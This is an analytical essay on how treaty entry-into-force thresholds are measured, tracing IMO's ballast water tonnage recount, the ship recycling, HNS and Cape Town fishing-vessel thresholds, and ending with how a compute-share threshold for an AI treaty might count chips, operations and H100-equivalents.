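Indonesia was never likely to supply the missing 2.07 percentage points. A survey of the world fleet by the Spanish shipowners' association, ANAVE (2016), gives the Indonesian flag 11.4 million gross tons at the start of 2015 and 12.4 million a year later, in both cases a little over 1 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage and about half of what was needed. The survey counts only cargo and passenger ships, and IMO's count is probably somewhat wider, but it would have had to include roughly twice as much Indonesian tonnage to close the gap.

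The threshold could therefore be met only if the existing parties' combined share of world tonnage had also grown since the date of the figures behind the 32.93 per cent. Those were probably the figures for 31 December 2014, the last regular set for treaty purposes. On ANAVE's figures, two of the parties moved in opposite directions during 2015. The Marshall Islands rose from 9.5 to 10.1 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, and Germany fell from 0.98 to 0.86 per cent. In early December the trade press, including Navigator Magazine's *Indonesia ratifies ballast water convention* (2015), reported that IMO considered the figures "very close" and was updating them with 2015 data.

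### Dues figures and treaty figures

On 16 December IMO sent its members the tonnages on which it would base their dues, taken from the June set rather than the December set it uses for treaties. In the June set, the 47 parties' fleets appeared to total just over 35 per cent. Industry sources told Seatrade Maritime News (2015) that the difference was as low as 0.02 or 0.03 points. On ANAVE's totals, that is between 230,000 and 360,000 gross tons. One of the largest container ships measures about 200,000 gross tons.

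The same company compiled both sets, but they could disagree because they described the fleets on different days and had been checked to different degrees. IMO knew that some parties had gained tonnage and others had lost it between June and November. It also acknowledged that the deadlines for calculating dues sometimes force the company to hand over figures before it can verify them, and that the December release contained some unverified figures. An unchecked list may still include a ship that has since moved to another flag. Such a mistake changes a few members' dues slightly, but when the parties are within 0.03 points of a threshold, one large ship on the wrong list could decide whether a treaty takes effect.

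Sekimizu asked for a complete verification of the tonnages as they stood when Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana deposited their instruments, rather than using the dues figures. IMO's procedures did not allow the result to change the dues, so for 2015 the organisation kept two sets of figures for the same fleets. A government could, at least in principle, have paid dues on ships that the verification had removed from its list. That seems acceptable, because it kept members' dues out of an argument about a treaty.

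### The recount

The first result came on 15 January 2016 (Port Strategy, *Requirement for BWM Convention not met*, 2016). According to IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* (2016), the 47 parties held "at most" 34.56 per cent. Checking would continue for up to three more weeks, but this upper limit was enough for IMO to conclude that the November deposits had not met the threshold. A limit on non-parties' consumption had similarly been enough for the Montreal Protocol.

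The completed verification gave 34.35 per cent, based on figures for 31 December 2015, although Sekimizu had asked for figures for the dates of deposit. The parties could have met the threshold on 24 or 26 November only if their share then fell by at least 0.65 percentage points in about five weeks. In IMO's later announcements, the largest change that no deposit can explain was about 0.13 points, over nearly three months.

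The following table lists the announcements and the date of the figures behind each of them, where IMO or the trade press gave one.

| Date | Parties | Share of world tonnage | Figures used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2015 | 45 | 32.93% | Probably 31 December 2014 |
| 16 December 2015 | 47 | Just over 35% | 30 June 2015, partly unverified |
| 15 January 2016 | 47 | At most 34.56% | Verification still under way |
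| Early 2016 | 47 | 34.35% | 31 December 2015, verified |
| 7 March 2016 | 48 | 34.82% | End of February 2016 |
| April 2016 | 49 | 34.79% | Revised since March |
| Mid-June 2016 | 51 | 34.87% | Not stated |
| 8 September 2016 | 52 | 35.1441% | Not stated, but IMO was recalculating monthly |
| 19 October 2016 | 53 | 53.28% | Not stated |

The size of the remaining gap in gross tons depends on which ships belong in the world total. The convention's list of definitions, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *International Convention for the Control and Management of Ships' Ballast Water* (2021), covers gross tonnage but not merchant shipping. ANAVE gives a world total of 1,148.0 million gross tons for merchant ships on 1 January 2016, and 1,211.2 million with other vessels included. The gap was therefore

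$$0.0065 \times 1{,}148.0 \approx 7.5 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.0065 \times 1{,}211.2 \approx 7.9 \text{ million gross tons}$$

A new party would have needed a fleet of this size. Belgium's, at 4.7 million gross tons, was too small. Portugal's, at 8.1 million, would have been just large enough, but only because owners had nearly doubled its register during 2015, from 4.5 million.

The parties could also have closed the gap by registering newly built ships, but that would have taken more tonnage, because new ships enlarge the world total as well. If $W$ is that total and $x$ the new tonnage,

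$$\frac{0.3435\,W + x}{W + x} = 0.35 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{0.0065}{0.65}\,W = 0.01\,W$$

That comes to 11.5 million gross tons on the merchant total, about the size of the whole Indonesian fleet.

The dues figures had put the parties' share at about 35.02 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the company would have had to move ships totalling about 8 million gross tons from parties' lists to those of other states to lower it to 34.35 per cent. IMO did not publish a breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the change came from ships that changed flag after June and how much from errors in the June lists.

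### From Belgium to Finland

Belgium joined on 7 March 2016. IMO (2016) put the parties' share of tonnage at 34.82 per cent and this time gave the date of its data, the end of February. Belgium's fleet accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.47 percentage points gained since the verification, and the rest came from changes in other fleets over two months.

Fiji became the 49th party soon afterwards, but the parties' combined share of world tonnage fell. In April IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC), 69th session, 18-22 April 2016* (2016) recorded it as 34.79 per cent. WPL Group's *Will Finland Tip the Ballast Water Convention Ratification Scales?* (2016) reports that Markus Helavuori, an IMO technical officer, told an industry forum that a review of world tonnage between March and April had lowered the share by 0.03 points. Saint Lucia and Peru then brought it to 34.87 per cent in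 June.

Finland's parliament had already approved the convention, and its fleet was about 0.14 per cent of world tonnage, slightly more than the 0.13 per cent the parties still needed. WPL Group warned that this might not be enough, because another review had begun at the end of May and could lower either Finland's share or the other parties'. In a press release quoted in PortNews' *Finland ratifies Convention for the Management of Ballast Water* (2016), Finland's transport ministry described the criteria as close to fulfilment and left the date to a calculation that IMO would make in September.

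By then IMO had begun to recalculate each flag state's total every month. Seatrade Maritime News' *Ballast water convention poised for adoption…again* (2016) attributes IMO's confidence in the new count to this change. Finland's ambassador handed over the instrument on 8 September 2016, and IMO announced the result the same day. IMO (2016) put the 52 parties' share of world tonnage at 35.1441 per cent, using four decimal places where its figures over the previous year had used two. The convention would therefore enter into force on 8 September 2017.

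Finland's fleet does not account for the whole step. Adding 0.14 to 34.87 gives 35.01 per cent, and IMO announced 35.14. The other 0.13 points, almost as much as Finland itself brought, must have come from newer figures for the 51 states that were already parties, or for the world total. This raises an awkward question about the date. If $f$ is Finland's share on the figures IMO used that day, the 51 earlier parties were still below the threshold only if

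$$35.1441 - f < 35 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f > 0.1441$$

The industry put Finland's share at 0.14 per cent, and ANAVE's tonnages give 0.137 per cent for merchant ships alone. Finland's share may have been slightly larger on IMO's count, so its deposit may have been decisive after all. It is about as likely that the other 51 states had already passed the tonnage threshold between June and September, without any new deposit.

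IMO counted the twelve months from Finland's deposit. If the parties had met the tonnage threshold earlier, then on a strict reading of the clause the convention would have entered into force some weeks before 8 September 2017. The depositary had good practical reasons to prefer a date everyone could identify, and no party had much to gain from proving an earlier one.

When Panama joined on 19 October 2016, IMO (2016) gave its share as 18.02 per cent and the new total as 53.28. The other 52 parties therefore held 35.26 per cent, 0.12 points more than on the day of Finland's deposit six weeks earlier. A fall of the same size would have left them only 0.02 points above the threshold.

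### What the uncertain date cost

The date of entry into force mattered to shipowners because it decided when they had to buy treatment equipment. ABS's *IMO's BWM Convention to Enter Into Force on 8 September 2017* (2016), a notice from an American classification society, describes the timetable IMO then planned. Ships built on or after the date of entry into force would need a system from the start. Older ships would need one by the first renewal of their oil pollution certificate after that date. The certificate normally lasts five years.

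A small change in the date of entry into force could therefore move a ship's deadline by years. Suppose a ship's certificate expired on 1 March 2017. If the convention had entered into force on 24 November 2016, the ship would have needed a treatment system by that March. With entry into force on 8 September 2017, the owner would have had until the following renewal, in March 2022. If renewals are spread evenly over five years, about 16 per cent of ships had one due in the 288 days between the two dates, or some 9,500 of the roughly 60,000 vessels the trade press expected the convention to affect.

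Owners could also change their deadline by renewing a certificate early. Indian Register of Shipping's *BWM Convention* (2016), a circular from another classification society, told owners in March that rescheduling might be worth the additional cost, but that some flag states might not allow it. An owner whose certificate ran out in January 2017, and who expected the November date to hold, might have paid for an early survey in October 2016 to have until October 2021 to comply. Once the date had moved to September 2017, the same owner could have renewed on schedule and waited until January 2022.

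The companies and societies that advise shipowners had to correct what they or the press had told them. Lloyd's Register told all owners and operators that the convention would not enter into force on 24 November 2016 "as predicted", and that it needed another 0.44 per cent of world tonnage. That figure came from the provisional result of January, and the final result soon made it out of date. IMCA's *IMO Ballast Water Management Convention* (2016), a note from a trade association of marine contractors, told members that the countdown had not started, contrary to reports. It added that one more government might be enough to start it, though five more turned out to be needed.

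During the check, the classification society Bureau Veritas told owners in its *News for Ballast Water Management Convention* that IMO had not confirmed the result, but it still recommended preparing for early voluntary compliance. Equipment makers and shipyards were also waiting for an entry-into-force date, because they had a very large number of refits to schedule.

Owners who ordered early probably did not lose all the money they spent, since most ships would have needed the equipment eventually. They mainly paid sooner than necessary. The tonnage count was also not the only source of difficulty. In its 2016 review, the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS) wrote of "many uncertainties" in implementing the convention, a broader complaint than one about the date.

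IMO had its own legal reason to want a fixed date, because governments had agreed on changes to the convention that they could not formally adopt until it was in force. When the new Secretary-General, Kitack Lim, announced the final result of the recount, he asked for more ratifications, partly so that governments could adopt these changes.

### Whether IMO was right to wait

The first argument for waiting is that the lead of 0.02 or 0.03 points was no larger than the 0.03 points that a routine review took off the parties' share the following spring. The lead was also calculated from lists that IMO knew were partly unverified and about five months older than the deposits. Waiting could not have postponed the treaty either, if the International Law Commission was right that an announcement only reports entry into force. If the recount had confirmed that the threshold was met, the convention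 would still have entered into force on 24 November 2016.

If the check had succeeded, governments that needed to pass legislation, and owners with a renewal due late in 2016, would have had certain notice for only 314 of the 366 days between Indonesia's deposit and the convention's entry into force, because the January announcement came 52 days after the deposit. IMO reduced the problem in December by publishing the date on which the convention would take effect if the check succeeded, so that readers of the notice could plan for it.

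A better objection is that IMO could have avoided most of the uncertainty. The ratifying states had been within a few percentage points of the threshold for some time, yet in the whole period of doubt IMO had only two dated sets of figures for treaty purposes, one of which it had to order specially. Monthly recalculation, which IMO adopted afterwards, would have shown in November roughly where the parties stood. One could also argue that the dues figures were the best official figures available in December, since governments had been able to correct them, and that a depositary should leave it to the states to decide whether to set aside official figures that favour entry into force. I do not think this argument succeeds when the margin was one or two ships, but it would have had some force if the dues figures had put the parties at 36 per cent.

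Sekimizu's statement of 24 November is harder to defend than the wait. He made the date conditional, but the condition was easy to overlook. The Motorship's *BWM Convention reaches ratification target, says IMO* included it in the first sentence but not in the headline. Seatrade Maritime News called the date "a racing certainty". The published size of the Indonesian fleet already indicated that the condition, as he had worded it, was unlikely to be met.

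IMO does not seem to have issued a formal notice that it later had to withdraw. Shanghai Maritime University's *BWM* lists the circulars on the convention. The title of the circular for Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana mentions only their accessions, while the title of the one for Finland adds "Entry into force". The false start of 2015 was therefore limited to statements and press reports, and IMO could correct it with another statement.

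### Had IMO announced first and recounted later

If IMO had notified governments on 16 December 2015 that the conditions were met on 24 November, and had then ordered the same recount, it would have had to send a second notice early in 2016, as the UN did in 1973 over the Statelessness Protocol. The treaty would not yet have applied to anyone, because the twelve-month wait before its obligations begin gives a depositary time to find a mistake. The damage would have been much like what happened anyway, except that more owners would have acted on the date and the depositary would have been more embarrassed.

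The consequences would have been more serious if nobody had recounted until after 24 November 2016, because parties would by then have been inspecting ships and punishing violations under a treaty that was not in force. Article 10 lets a port state detain or exclude a ship, and article 3(3) requires parties to apply the rules to ships of non-parties so that those ships are not treated more favourably. Greek and Maltese ships would therefore have been subject to the rules although their governments had not yet joined the convention.

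An owner whose ship had been held in port could not easily have used the convention to get compensation. Article 12 grants it for undue detention or delay, but the owner could hardly rely on article 12 while arguing that the convention was not in force. The claim would have had to rest on the port state's own law, and the result might have differed between countries, because a state has wide powers over foreign ships in its ports and may have written the ballast water rules into its legislation with a fixed date. If the legislation instead applied from the day the convention entered into force, a court would have had to decide whether a mistaken notice of entry into force was enough. Amendments adopted under the convention's procedure in those months would have been open to the same doubt.

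The mistake might also have gone uncorrected. By November 2016 Panama had joined, the parties held more than half of world tonnage, and hardly any government would have wanted to reopen the previous year's figures. The Vienna Convention allows the negotiating states to agree on a date of entry into force, and one could try to infer agreement on the announced date from their silence. But that would take the consent of all the negotiating states, including those that had stayed out, and their ships would have been the ones with a reason to complain. On the verified figures, the convention would have entered into force 288 days too early.

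## Thresholds that depend on figures from the ratifying states

When IMO doubted its tonnage figures in 2015, it could order a recount from the company that keeps the register of ships. No register directly provides the figures needed for three IMO treaties that governments adopted between 2009 and 2012. Their thresholds depend on the tonnage of ships a country scraps, the chemical cargo its ports receive, and the number of large fishing vessels under its flag. IMO calculated scrapping volumes from published statistics. For the other two treaties it relied on the states' own data, as the UN had for the Montreal Protocol. It made a cargo report a condition of ratifying the chemical cargo treaty, and it accepted the fishing fleet figures that governments declared.

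### Ship recycling and the best year in ten

The Hong Kong Convention of 2009 sets safety and environmental rules for scrapping ships. Under article 17, it would enter into force 24 months after at least 15 states had joined whose merchant fleets together made up at least 40 per cent of the world's gross tonnage. Those states' "combined maximum annual ship recycling volume" during the preceding ten years also had to equal at least 3 per cent of the gross tonnage of their fleets. The recycling condition presumably protects shipowners from having to use approved yards that did not exist.

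"Combined maximum" could mean the most tonnage the states scrapped together in any one year, or the sum of each state's best year. Suppose one country scrapped 6 million gross tons in a year when its neighbour scrapped 1 million, and in another year they scrapped 2 and 5 million. Their best joint year comes to 7 million, but their separate best years add up to 11 million. IMO's environment committee chose the second, more generous method in July 2009, in the resolution *Calculation of Recycling Capacity for Meeting the Entry-into-Force Conditions*. The resolution leaves the final determination to IMO's Secretary-General as depositary. For each state, he looks up the tonnage scrapped in each of the ten preceding years in *World Casualty Statistics*, a Lloyd's Register-Fairplay annual, and takes the highest figure. Ratifying states send no recycling figures, so they cannot withhold or distort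 them.

IMO calls the result capacity, but it measures the tonnage actually recycled, which varies a great deal from year to year. *A Statistical Overview of Ship Recycling* (Mikelis 2008), a survey by an IMO official, puts world recycling at 19.5 million gross tons in 1999 and 4.3 million in 2006, when high freight rates kept old ships trading. If the clause had used the latest year's volume, all the world's yards together could not have satisfied it in 2006, because 3 per cent of 40 per cent of that year's world fleet was about 8.7 million gross tons.

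The statistics also change after publication, because owners and brokers report some ships late and some ships recorded as scrapped turn out to be still trading. For 1998, Mikelis found 12.3 million gross tons in that year's edition and 14.5 million in the database by January 2007, 18 per cent more. The resolution refers to the table in "that year's" edition, which seems to exclude later corrections. This keeps the figures stable but, if most corrections are upward, slightly too low.

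### How a large fleet could push the treaty away

A new party adds its fleet to the denominator of the recycling condition, and if it scraps few ships it adds almost nothing to the numerator. In September 2021, according to IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2021), the 17 parties had 426,940,146 gross tons, or 29.77 per cent of the world fleet, and a recycling volume of 13,950,584. They already met the recycling condition, at 3.27 per cent, but with little room to grow:

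$$\frac{13{,}950{,}584}{0.03} - 426{,}940{,}146 \approx 38.1 \text{ million gross tons}$$

That was 2.7 per cent of the world fleet, while the parties needed another 10.2 per cent to meet the tonnage condition. No group of states with ships but no recycling yards could have met both the tonnage and recycling conditions. The table shows the effect of adding an invented flag state with 12 per cent of world tonnage and no recycling yards, and an invented recycling state that recycled 6 million gross tons in its best year and has a negligible fleet.

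| Parties | Share of world tonnage | Recycling volume as a share of their fleets | Both met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 states of 2021 | 29.8% | 3.27% | No |
| With the flag state | 41.8% | 2.33% | No |
| With the recycling state | 29.8% | 4.67% | No |
| With both | 41.8% | 3.33% | Yes |

Five countries did about 98 per cent of the world's ship recycling in the decade to 2020. India and Turkey had already joined, which left Bangladesh, China and Pakistan as the realistic candidates for the recycling state. Because the world fleet was growing, the recycling volume that parties with exactly 40 per cent of world tonnage would have needed rose from 12.5 million gross tons in 2011 to 17.2 million in 2020.

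Bangladesh and Liberia deposited their instruments together on 26 June 2023. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023) gives the 22 parties' share of world tonnage as 45.81 per cent and their recycling volume as 23,848,453 gross tons, "equivalent to 3.31% of the required recycling volume". The percentage must be of the parties' combined fleet tonnage, which implies a total of about 720 million gross tons. If Liberia had acceded without Bangladesh, the ratio of recycling volume to fleet tonnage would have been about 1.9 per cent on the 2021 volumes.

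Even with Bangladesh, the parties could have added only about 74 million gross tons before the ratio fell below the required level. The Marshall Islands had about a tenth of world merchant tonnage in 2016. If it still did in 2023 and had joined before that June, the ratio would have been about 2.7 per cent, and the treaty would not have met its conditions even though its parties held 56 per cent of world tonnage instead of 46. A government hostile to the convention could in theory have delayed it by ratifying. IMO's published calculations use every party, although the clause could be read as satisfied whenever any group of 15 or more parties meets all the conditions.

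Once the conditions are met, they stay met even if more fleets join later. The Hong Kong Convention entered into force on 26 June 2025 (Schuler, *Hong Kong Convention Enters Into Force*, 2025).

### No cargo report, no ratification

The convention on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) compensates people harmed by accidents with chemicals and similar cargoes at sea. Shipowners' insurance pays first, then a fund financed by the companies that receive such cargo. To enter into force, the original 1996 version needed 12 states, four of them with at least 2 million gross tons of shipping each. Article 46, reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law, also required IMO's Secretary-General to have received information that companies liable to contribute in those states took in at least 40 million tonnes of cargo in the preceding calendar year. Only cargo for the fund's general account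 counts, which is chiefly chemicals and some bulk solids. Oil and liquefied gases have separate accounts.

The threshold depended on cargo data from governments, but by March 2008 eight of the ten states that had ratified had submitted none, according to IOPC Funds' *Report on the First Meeting of the Fifth Intersessional Working Group* (2008). The IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of oil spills from tankers, were hosting talks on how to rescue the treaty. Norway's delegation blamed packaged goods, since nobody had found a practical way to collect data on dangerous substances in drums and containers, and it warned of "large-scale and long-term under-reporting".

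Governments responded in 2010 with a protocol that left the numbers in the threshold unchanged. They took packaged goods out of the cargo that counts, while still compensating victims of accidents with them and raising the shipowner's liability limit to make up for it. They also changed what ratifying requires. Under article 20 of IMO's *Protocol of 2010 to the International Convention on Liability and Compensation* (2010):

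- a state must send its cargo totals for the preceding calendar year with its instrument, and the Secretary-General must not accept an instrument without them
- the state must then report every year by 31 May until the protocol enters into force for it
- a state that misses a report is "temporarily suspended from being a Contracting State" until it sends the data

After entry into force, the fund will refuse to pay for damage in a state with missing reports, and the refusal becomes permanent if the state does not submit them within a year of a warning. Claims for death and injury are exempt. The rule can hurt fishing communities and hotel owners, who have no control over whether a ministry submits its reports.

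Each government adds up its national total, and IMO adds those totals together. IMO's non-binding *Guidelines on reporting of HNS contributing cargo* (2013) recommend that companies report how much contributing cargo they receive and that a national authority with powers to inspect accounts check the figures. An official then signs a form stating that the figures are correct, or a separate declaration if the country received no such cargo. Before the treaty enters into force, IMO does not see the companies' names or individual quantities.

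These guidelines leave some room for countries to count differently in good faith. Only companies that receive more than 20,000 tonnes a year owe contributions to the general account, so only their cargo counts toward the threshold. But the guidelines suggest collecting reports from 15,000 tonnes upwards to identify future contributors, and a ministry that added up every report would overstate its total. Under a rule borrowed from the oil funds, a cargo bound for a German factory counts as Dutch if it passes through a storage tank in Rotterdam, but as German if the ship pumps it straight into a river barge.

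### Twelve reports by 29 May 2026

In January 2026 the protocol had eight parties, which had received 22,153,250 tonnes of the relevant cargo in 2024. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden joined at a meeting of IMO's legal committee in April and reported 27,843,245 tonnes for 2025, according to IOPC Funds' *Status of the 2010 HNS Convention* (2026). The two figures total nearly 50 million tonnes, but they cover different years, so the count had to wait until the first eight states reported for 2025.

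IMO's depositary notice, *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026), gives 29 May 2026 as the date the requirements were fulfilled and 29 November 2027 as the date of entry into force. It lists every state's figure, unlike the UN's notice for the Paris Agreement. The table compares these figures with the 2020 figures in IMO's *2020 data on contributing cargo pursuant to article 28(2)(a)(ii)* (2022), when the protocol had six parties.

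| State | Tonnes received in 2020 | Tonnes received in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | not a party | 11,470,207 |
| Belgium | not a party | 9,703,718 |
| Türkiye | 4,571,484 | 7,632,838 |
| South Africa | 6,004,293 | 4,739,724 |
| France | not a party | 3,828,298 |
| Sweden | not a party | 3,645,810 |
| Germany | not a party | 3,023,510 |
| Canada | 1,330,318 | 2,203,227 |
| Norway | 1,890,005 | 1,896,108 |
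| Denmark | 790,784 | 949,272 |
| Estonia | 69,471 | 391,405 |
| Slovakia | not a party | 0 |
| Total | 14,656,355 | 49,484,117 |

The 2022 circular describes its figures as "measured in million tonnes", although they are clearly in tonnes. This is the same kind of error as Niue's in the Paris table, but this one had no effect because the total in the text is correct.

The date is slightly uncertain. After the April deposits, the other eight states needed to report only 12.2 million tonnes between them to bring the total to 40 million, and Türkiye and South Africa alone reported 12.4 million. The Secretary-General may therefore have had information showing 40 million tonnes before the last report arrived, and on a literal reading the eighteen months would run from the day he had it. IMO instead waited for all the reports. The HNS Convention website's *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010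 Protocol* (2026) describes 29 May as the day it was confirmed that all the contracting states had reported.

Waiting was sensible because the protocol needed twelve parties and had exactly twelve. Any party that missed the 31 May deadline would have been suspended, leaving eleven. Even Slovakia, which has no coast, had to file a report of zero on time. Finland became the thirteenth party when it ratified on 30 June. The two possible dates were at most about six weeks apart.

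The HNS clause is also worded differently from the tonnage clauses. Those require fleets to "constitute" a share of world tonnage, which they can do whether or not anyone has counted them, while the HNS clause requires that the Secretary-General "has received information" of 40 million tonnes. If Belgium found next year that it had over-reported by 300,000 tonnes, the true total would still be above 40 million. If the true total turned out to be 39 million, a state could argue that the protocol had never met its conditions, but the wording better supports the reply that the Secretary-General had received the information and the entry-into-force date stands.

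### Fishing vessels as governments declare them

The Cape Town Agreement of 2012 sets safety standards for fishing vessels. Two earlier treaties on the subject, from 1977 and 1993, never entered into force. Article 4(1) of IMO's *Cape Town Agreement of 2012* (2012) requires ratification by at least 22 states that together have 3,600 or more fishing vessels at least 24 metres long and "operating on the high seas". The agreement enters into force 12 months after this threshold is met.

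The clause uses a fixed number, as the IMCO convention did, so nobody needs a world total. According to IMO (2026), the world has more than 45,000 fishing vessels of that length, so the threshold is about 8 per cent of them. But neither article 4 nor the article on ratification requires a state to send a number, and the treaty has no penalty for not sending one. Ghana had already acceded when it declared its 79 vessels in a separate communication in February 2026. Under the HNS protocol, IMO would have had to refuse Ghana's instrument because it arrived without the figure.

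The treaty had the required 22 states well before it had enough vessels. When Namibia became the 23rd party, IMO put the total at 2,935 vessels, 665 short of the threshold. Argentina brought the total past the threshold on 24 February 2026, when it declared 467 vessels. IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for entry into force* (2026) gives 28 states and 3,754 vessels, with entry into force on 24 February 2027. The notice does not mention any check of the figures.

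The surplus was 154 vessels, or about one in 24 of those declared. It is uncertain whether all of them fit the clause, partly because states can measure size differently. The Agreement's annex lets governments treat 300 gross tons as equivalent to 24 metres, but *How the Cape Town Agreement Can Improve Commercial Fishing Safety* (2022), a guide from Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation that campaigned for the treaty, reports that flag states can declare vessels from 100 gross tons. Many 24-metre boats measure well under 300 tons, so the lower figure may be closer to the text, but it may also let in some boats that are too short. Figures from states that counted by length, by 300 tons and by 100 tons are therefore not directly comparable.

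The other reason is that some of the declarations are old. Denmark acceded in August 2015 and Belgium in May 2018, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Cape Town Agreement of 2012*, and the Agreement has no annual reports like those under the HNS protocol. IMO's total therefore seems to add declarations made more than ten years apart, although the clause refers to the vessels that states have when the threshold is met. A modest decline in the fleets of the states that joined early would have eliminated the surplus. Nobody appears to have challenged the result, and a state would have had to examine 28 national registers to check it.

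### What a government gains from a wrong figure

A government that wants a treaty in force gains from overstating its holdings only if the total would otherwise fall short and the false figure costs it nothing. The Cape Town Agreement met the second condition, because nobody pays dues or levies on declared vessels. Pew Charitable Trusts describes the declaration as "purely an administrative formality". Some governments also had a political reason to hurry, because 51 states had signed a pledge to ratify by October 2022 and the treaty was still short of vessels more than three years after that date. None of this is evidence that anyone inflated a figure. Argentina declared 467 vessels, and its declaration alone would have changed the outcome only if it had 312 or fewer, which would mean it overstated its fleet by about half.

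No company will pay anything on the 2025 HNS figures that met the threshold, because the fund will base its initial contributions on cargo received in 2026, the year before the protocol enters into force. The reports for 2026 will be a useful check on the 2025 figures because they must name the companies liable to pay. A state that inflated its 2025 total would have to report a sudden fall or name companies that did not receive the cargo, and the fund could then invoice those companies.

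The published totals show no sign of overstatement. The eight earlier parties reported 21.6 million tonnes for 2025, about 2 per cent less than for 2024, although 2025 was the only year in which a higher figure could have helped to meet the threshold. They also had little need to exaggerate once the four new parties had reported. The Dutch and Belgian figures mattered most, since removing either would have brought the total below 40 million. The threshold would have been missed only if the twelve states had together overstated their cargo by about 9.5 million tonnes.

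Fear of levies works in the other direction, and there is clearer evidence of it. It gives governments a reason to delay ratification, and companies that report their own receipts a reason to report too little. IMO and IOPC Funds' *Facilitation of the Entry into Force and Harmonized Interpretation* (2026) records that Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced at IMO's Assembly in November 2025 that they would ratify together "to ensure a level playing field". A chemical importer in Antwerp would be at a disadvantage if its competitor in Rotterdam did not have to contribute.

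Large swings in the reports are hard to interpret. Estonia's oil receipts fell from 22.8 million tonnes in 2020 to 0.9 million in 2025, while its general account cargo rose more than fivefold. The war in Ukraine and sanctions on Russian oil might explain the fall in oil, or officials might have changed what they counted. IMO publishes the figures in its circulars without comment. Oil does not count towards the threshold, and general account cargo rose by only about 320,000 tonnes.

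### Questioning a government's figure

The oil funds have collected similar reports for decades, and their main problem is states that don't report. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports outstanding, according to IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026). The Dominican Republic had sent none for any year since 1999, and Syria none since 2009. But by 1 October 2025, 95 of the 124 governments and territories that had to report for 2024 had done so, and IOPC Funds' *Submission of Oil Reports* (2025) estimates that they covered 97 per cent of the expected oil. The missing reports would therefore have little effect on a threshold in tonnes, but they would reduce a count of states with complete reports by nearly a quarter.

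Since 2016 the oil funds have put pressure on governments by postponing payments to the public authorities of any state with two or more overdue reports, though other victims in the country can still be paid. In November 2023 the funds' members went further and authorised the director to send invoices based on estimates. The secretariat used what it calls trusted sources to estimate the oil received in six states, including Panama and Syria. It sent each government the figure and invited it to submit the missing reports or comment. In March 2025 it sent out the invoices where it had received no comments.

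IMO has no comparable procedure for the HNS or Cape Town thresholds. Its Secretary-General can refuse an HNS instrument submitted without data, but the protocol has no rule for data he does not believe. He could ask the government to explain, and if it stood by its figure, he would have to treat this as a difference between a state and the depositary. Estimates would also be harder to use before a treaty is in force, because there would be no assembly to approve them. The oil funds already had an assembly, so their members could vote to let the director rely on estimates. By then, the Dominican Republic's first missing report was more than twenty years old.

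## What a compute share would have to measure

IMO could look up ships in a register and ask governments how much cargo their ports received. AI compute has no international register, and no treaty obliges governments to report it. The best public figures are estimates, most of them from Epoch AI, an independent research institute that uses company accounts, analysts' reports and customs records. Drafters of a compute threshold would have little besides these estimates to help them choose a unit, an attribution rule, a reference date and a source. Any of these choices can move a state's share by several percentage points, whereas a disputed 0.03 points was enough to put the ballast water convention in doubt.

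### Chips, operations, H100-equivalents and watts

The simplest unit is the chip, but newer chips perform much better than older ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, found that performance per chip in the leading systems grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025. A count of chips therefore favours states that keep old machines. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their computing power, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's estimates (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

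A chip's rated speed, in operations per second, depends on the length of the numbers it handles. AI chips work with numbers 32, 16 or 8 bits long, and shorter numbers are less precise but allow more operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and about twice as many at 8 bits. Some chips have no 8-bit format suited to AI training.

Analysts often convert a fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. For a share, the reference chip cancels out:

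$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} P_i / P_H}{\sum_{j \in N} P_j / P_H} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} P_i}{\sum_{j \in N} P_j}$$

Here $P_i$ is the total speed of state $i$'s chips and $P_H$ is the speed of one H100. The number of H100-equivalents depends on how $P_i$ is measured when chips use different number formats. Pilz and colleagues mostly take a chip's speed in the shortest format it supports and divide it by the H100's 8-bit speed, so a chip without an 8-bit format counts for half as much as it would if both chips were compared at 16 bits. In one table they compare 16-bit speeds instead, and they warn that the H100-equivalent is not a standardised measurement.

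*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), removes that penalty by multiplying operations by the length of the numbers. A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders. It rounds the H100's speed to 990 trillion operations per second. The rounding would not affect a share, but it could matter for a threshold that required a fixed number of H100-equivalents.

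Suppose Ardenia has 100,000 new chips and Belmark has 300,000 older ones. Each of Ardenia's chips performs 2,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 4,000 trillion at 8 bits, and draws 1,000 watts. Each of Belmark's chips performs 400 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, has no 8-bit format, and draws 400 watts.

| Unit | Ardenia | Belmark | Ardenia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 300,000 | 25% |
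| Electrical power | 100 MW | 120 MW | 45% |
| 16-bit operations per second | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 63% |
| H100-equivalents, compared at 16 bits | 202,000 | 121,000 | 63% |
| H100-equivalents, shortest format | 202,000 | 61,000 | 77% |

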